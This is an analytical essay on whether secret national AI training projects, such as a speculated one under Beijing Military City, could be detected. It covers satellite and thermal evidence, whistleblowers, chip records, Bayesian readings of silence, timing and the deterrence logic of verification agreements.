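In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that the military city could also hide a huge data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and presents this as his personal opinion. He points out that heavy security there would surprise nobody and that the *Financial Times* has reported signs of underground construction.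 A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

These are reasons a data center would fit there, but they aren't evidence that one exists. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but says China would conceal any evidence of a secret program. The site is also less exceptional than he suggests. He compares its 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the floor area of Meta's buildings, and the land around them covers more than 2,000 acres.

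An analyst could test part of the idea by using a thermal satellite to measure the temperature of a nearby lake. A lake loses very roughly an extra 20 to 40 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius that its surface is warmer than usual. The 130 MW from 100,000 H100s would therefore warm a lake of one square kilometer by three to six degrees, which the satellite could detect. A normal temperature would be evidence against a large data center using the lake for cooling, but the heat could leave some other way. A warm lake would show only that something nearby was giving off heat, which could be the computers in a command center.

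Power records may not reveal a secret data center either. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military site might be able to power itself covertly. They also warn that some ways of detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other structures.

An insider or an inspector could settle the matter, but a military command center is among the last places a government would open to inspectors. ChatGPT generated the article's illustration of excavators digging at the site. Webster says so in the caption, but anyone who shared the picture without the caption could make it look like evidence.

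### What hearing nothing is worth

The lack of evidence from the Beijing complex tells outsiders little, because they would probably have none whether or not it hid a data center. Silence is informative only if a real project would probably have produced a report. If p is the chance of a secret project before anyone looks, and m is the chance that every channel would miss it, then

chance of a project after silence = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

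Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret project. If it does, insiders have a 50% chance of revealing it, satellite images 40% and chip records 30%. If the three channels are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. Silence from all three then lowers the chance of a project from 10% to about 2.3%, which is (0.1 × 0.21) ÷ (0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9).

If the two weaker channels find nothing that the best one misses, m is 0.5, and silence lowers the chance only to about 5.3%.

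The next table adds other starting points and a closed state, where the three probabilities might be 10%, 5% and 1%. All these inputs are guesses.

| Chance before | Three independent channels | Only the best channel counts | Closed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 46% |

In the closed state, silence hardly changes anyone's mind, whether they trusted the government or suspected it. Even with good channels, someone who initially put the chance of a secret project at 50% would still put it at about one in six after hearing nothing.

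A lack of reports is also not evidence if nobody was looking. If analysts would recognize a site 40% of the time when they study images of it, but they study only a quarter of the places where it could be, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

Inspectors could make employees' silence more informative. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, with visits of equal length so that nobody stands out. Silence from 300 people is better evidence that there was no violation if each of them has had a safe, private chance to report one.

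### Which channels fail together

Satellite images, thermal cameras and neighbors can all fail together. An owner can hide the chips from all three by putting them in a steelworks that is already hot, loud and connected to a large power line. Analysts also use news and tips to decide where to look in satellite images, so keeping a project out of the news makes it less likely that anyone will examine the right image.

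Insiders and satellites are more independent sources of evidence when a company is hiding training from its own government than when a state is hiding it. The company can limit what its staff know, but it can't stop a satellite company from photographing the roof or an electrician from talking. A state can also imprison informants, withhold permits and censor local news, so several channels may fail for the same reason.

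Chip records probably come closest to an independent check on a closed state, because many suppliers are in other countries. A Chinese secrecy law does not bind an employee of a Taiwanese chip factory. But this advantage disappears if the chips come from a domestic manufacturer, and smugglers often evade the records. By Epoch AI's central estimate, more than half of the computing capacity smuggled into China has never appeared in a public allegation.

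Hiding from one channel can also increase the risk of being caught by another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would struggle to find. Few companies know how to build one, so the owner might have to hire people who could report it. Building underground also takes more workers and money. Estimating each channel separately, as if the violator weren't trying to avoid the others, may therefore miss the risks that hiding creates.

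The figures of 50%, 40% and 30% are best read as averages over many possible projects. A careful violator, the kind an agreement most needs to catch, would choose a design that lowered all three.

### Finding out in time

A detection probability means little without a time limit. Suppose the three independent channels together have a 79% chance of finding a project over two years, and the daily chance of detection is constant. The table shows their chance of finding it before training ends. The last column allows 60 days for investigators to confirm the report and governments to act.

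| Project | Found before training ends | Found at least 60 days before |
|---|---|---|
| 29-day run in a known data center | 6% | 0% |
| 293-day run in a known data center | 47% | 39% |
| One year of construction, then a 29-day run | 57% | 51% |
| One year of construction, then a 293-day run | 76% | 72% |

Outsiders get most of their warning from a new site while it is being built. The first two rows are probably too optimistic, because images and chip records help little with such runs. Silence is also weak evidence at first, since 30 days without a report would lower a 10% suspicion only to 9.4%.

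More frequent checks can help. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could declare their computing every few days instead of every few months. They estimate that the cost of most methods rises roughly in proportion to their speed. Citizens have no such option, since nobody can schedule when an employee decides to speak.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." His point is strongest for a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists. If a violator needs many more months to turn the model into an advantage, late discovery still gives other countries time to respond. The plan in *Introducing Plan A* relies on such a delay.

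### Would a large project be found?

Published judgments range from fairly confident to very doubtful, partly because they assume different conditions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements. It expects that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years. But they would have to build and install special monitoring hardware, so this conclusion is weak evidence that citizens working alone could detect secret training.

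Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out smaller hidden sites.

Webster takes the most skeptical position, arguing that a determined closed state would leave outsiders nothing to find. This is hard to refute because every search that finds nothing is consistent with it. However, outsiders eventually exposed large weapons programs in the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, which is evidence against the extreme version of the argument. That history supports a weaker version, that exposure can take many years.

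| Source | Judgment | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | States could verify many agreements | Major investment, cooperation inside data centers |
| *Introducing Plan A* | The two governments could locate 98.5% of chips | A working deal between the United States and China |
| Baker and colleagues | States could eventually be confident, but the reliability of staff reports is unclear | Several layers of checks, after more research |
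| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 hidden H100-equivalents remain possible | An owner who actively hides them |
| Scher | AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programs | Research that needs few chips |
| Webster | A closed state would conceal any evidence | Public sources only |

Most of these judgments are compatible. Governments with an agreement to inspect data centers and track every new chip could be fairly confident about large projects while citizens with satellite images remained unsure. In an open country without such an agreement, a new site with 100,000 chips would probably become public soon. In China, the lack of public evidence is weak grounds for ruling out a site with 10,000 chips, and even weaker grounds for ruling out an undeclared run in a large, publicly known data center.

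### Who decides what is adequate?

Evidence can show how large a project could be and still escape notice, but governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept. Daley illustrates this with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the talks covered on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed these inspections.

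Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how opponents of an agreement can use uncertainty against it. A country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

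The same could happen with AI. An opponent could quote Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that 10,000 chips could be hidden, and a supporter could quote their view that 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Both quotes would be accurate, but a country would still have to decide whether to sign an agreement that might miss 10,000 chips.

More inspection would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also reveal secrets. Daley takes this point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which satellites can see, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors have to enter a factory to see what a fermenter is making, and may learn commercial secrets there.

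Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are large and visible, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are. AI adds to this risk because a government can store harmless-looking data and analyze it later with better models.

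He expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty leads the other side to demand more access. He proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a country has complied and lets that country check what the inspectors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. He also proposes that experts test possible ways to cheat before governments harden their positions, as scientists did for two decades before the later nuclear test ban treaty.

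The circle is plausible, but Daley does not measure its strength, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted short-notice inspections despite similar fears. Citizens' methods partly avoid the problem, because a neighbor or a satellite company needs no access to the site. But Daley warns that official data reveals more when analysts combine it with satellite images, hiring records and publications. Better public research could therefore make a government less willing to share anything else.

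### How much risk would deter a violator?

An agreement may not need near-certain detection if the risk of exposure is enough to discourage cheating. Scher and colleagues include whistleblowers in their treaty partly because the chance that someone will speak out could deter violations.

How much risk is enough depends on what the violator could gain or lose. Let G be the value of a successful secret run, L the cost of the punishment and d the chance of discovery. If discovery stops the run in time, the violator gets the punishment without the gain. Cheating is then a bad bet when

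d > G ÷ (G + L)

If discovery comes too late, the violator still keeps the gain, so cheating is a bad bet only when d > G ÷ L.

| Punishment compared with the gain | Chance needed if discovery is in time | Chance needed if discovery is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as large | 10% | 11% |
| Equal | 50% | Even certain discovery only breaks even |
| One ninth as large | 90% | No chance is high enough |

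The closed-state channels in the earlier example together had only a 15% chance of detecting secret training, so their silence gave little reassurance. They could still deter a government that faced a punishment nine times as large as its gain. Channels far too weak to prove compliance can therefore still deter violations.

It is least reliable when the stakes are highest. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this would be in the bottom row of the table, where only early and nearly certain detection would deter it.

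Deterrence can also work on the people a violator needs. Scher suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers who want to rent chips for one. A researcher who receives a real offer would then have to consider that it might be a trap. Stings would work best in countries where the police want to stop secret training, and hardly at all where the government is running it.

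All of this assumes that somebody punishes the violator, since a government that expects no punishment has little reason to fear detection. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what response would deter a violation. When Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, Britain and the United States protested in private, and the program continued.
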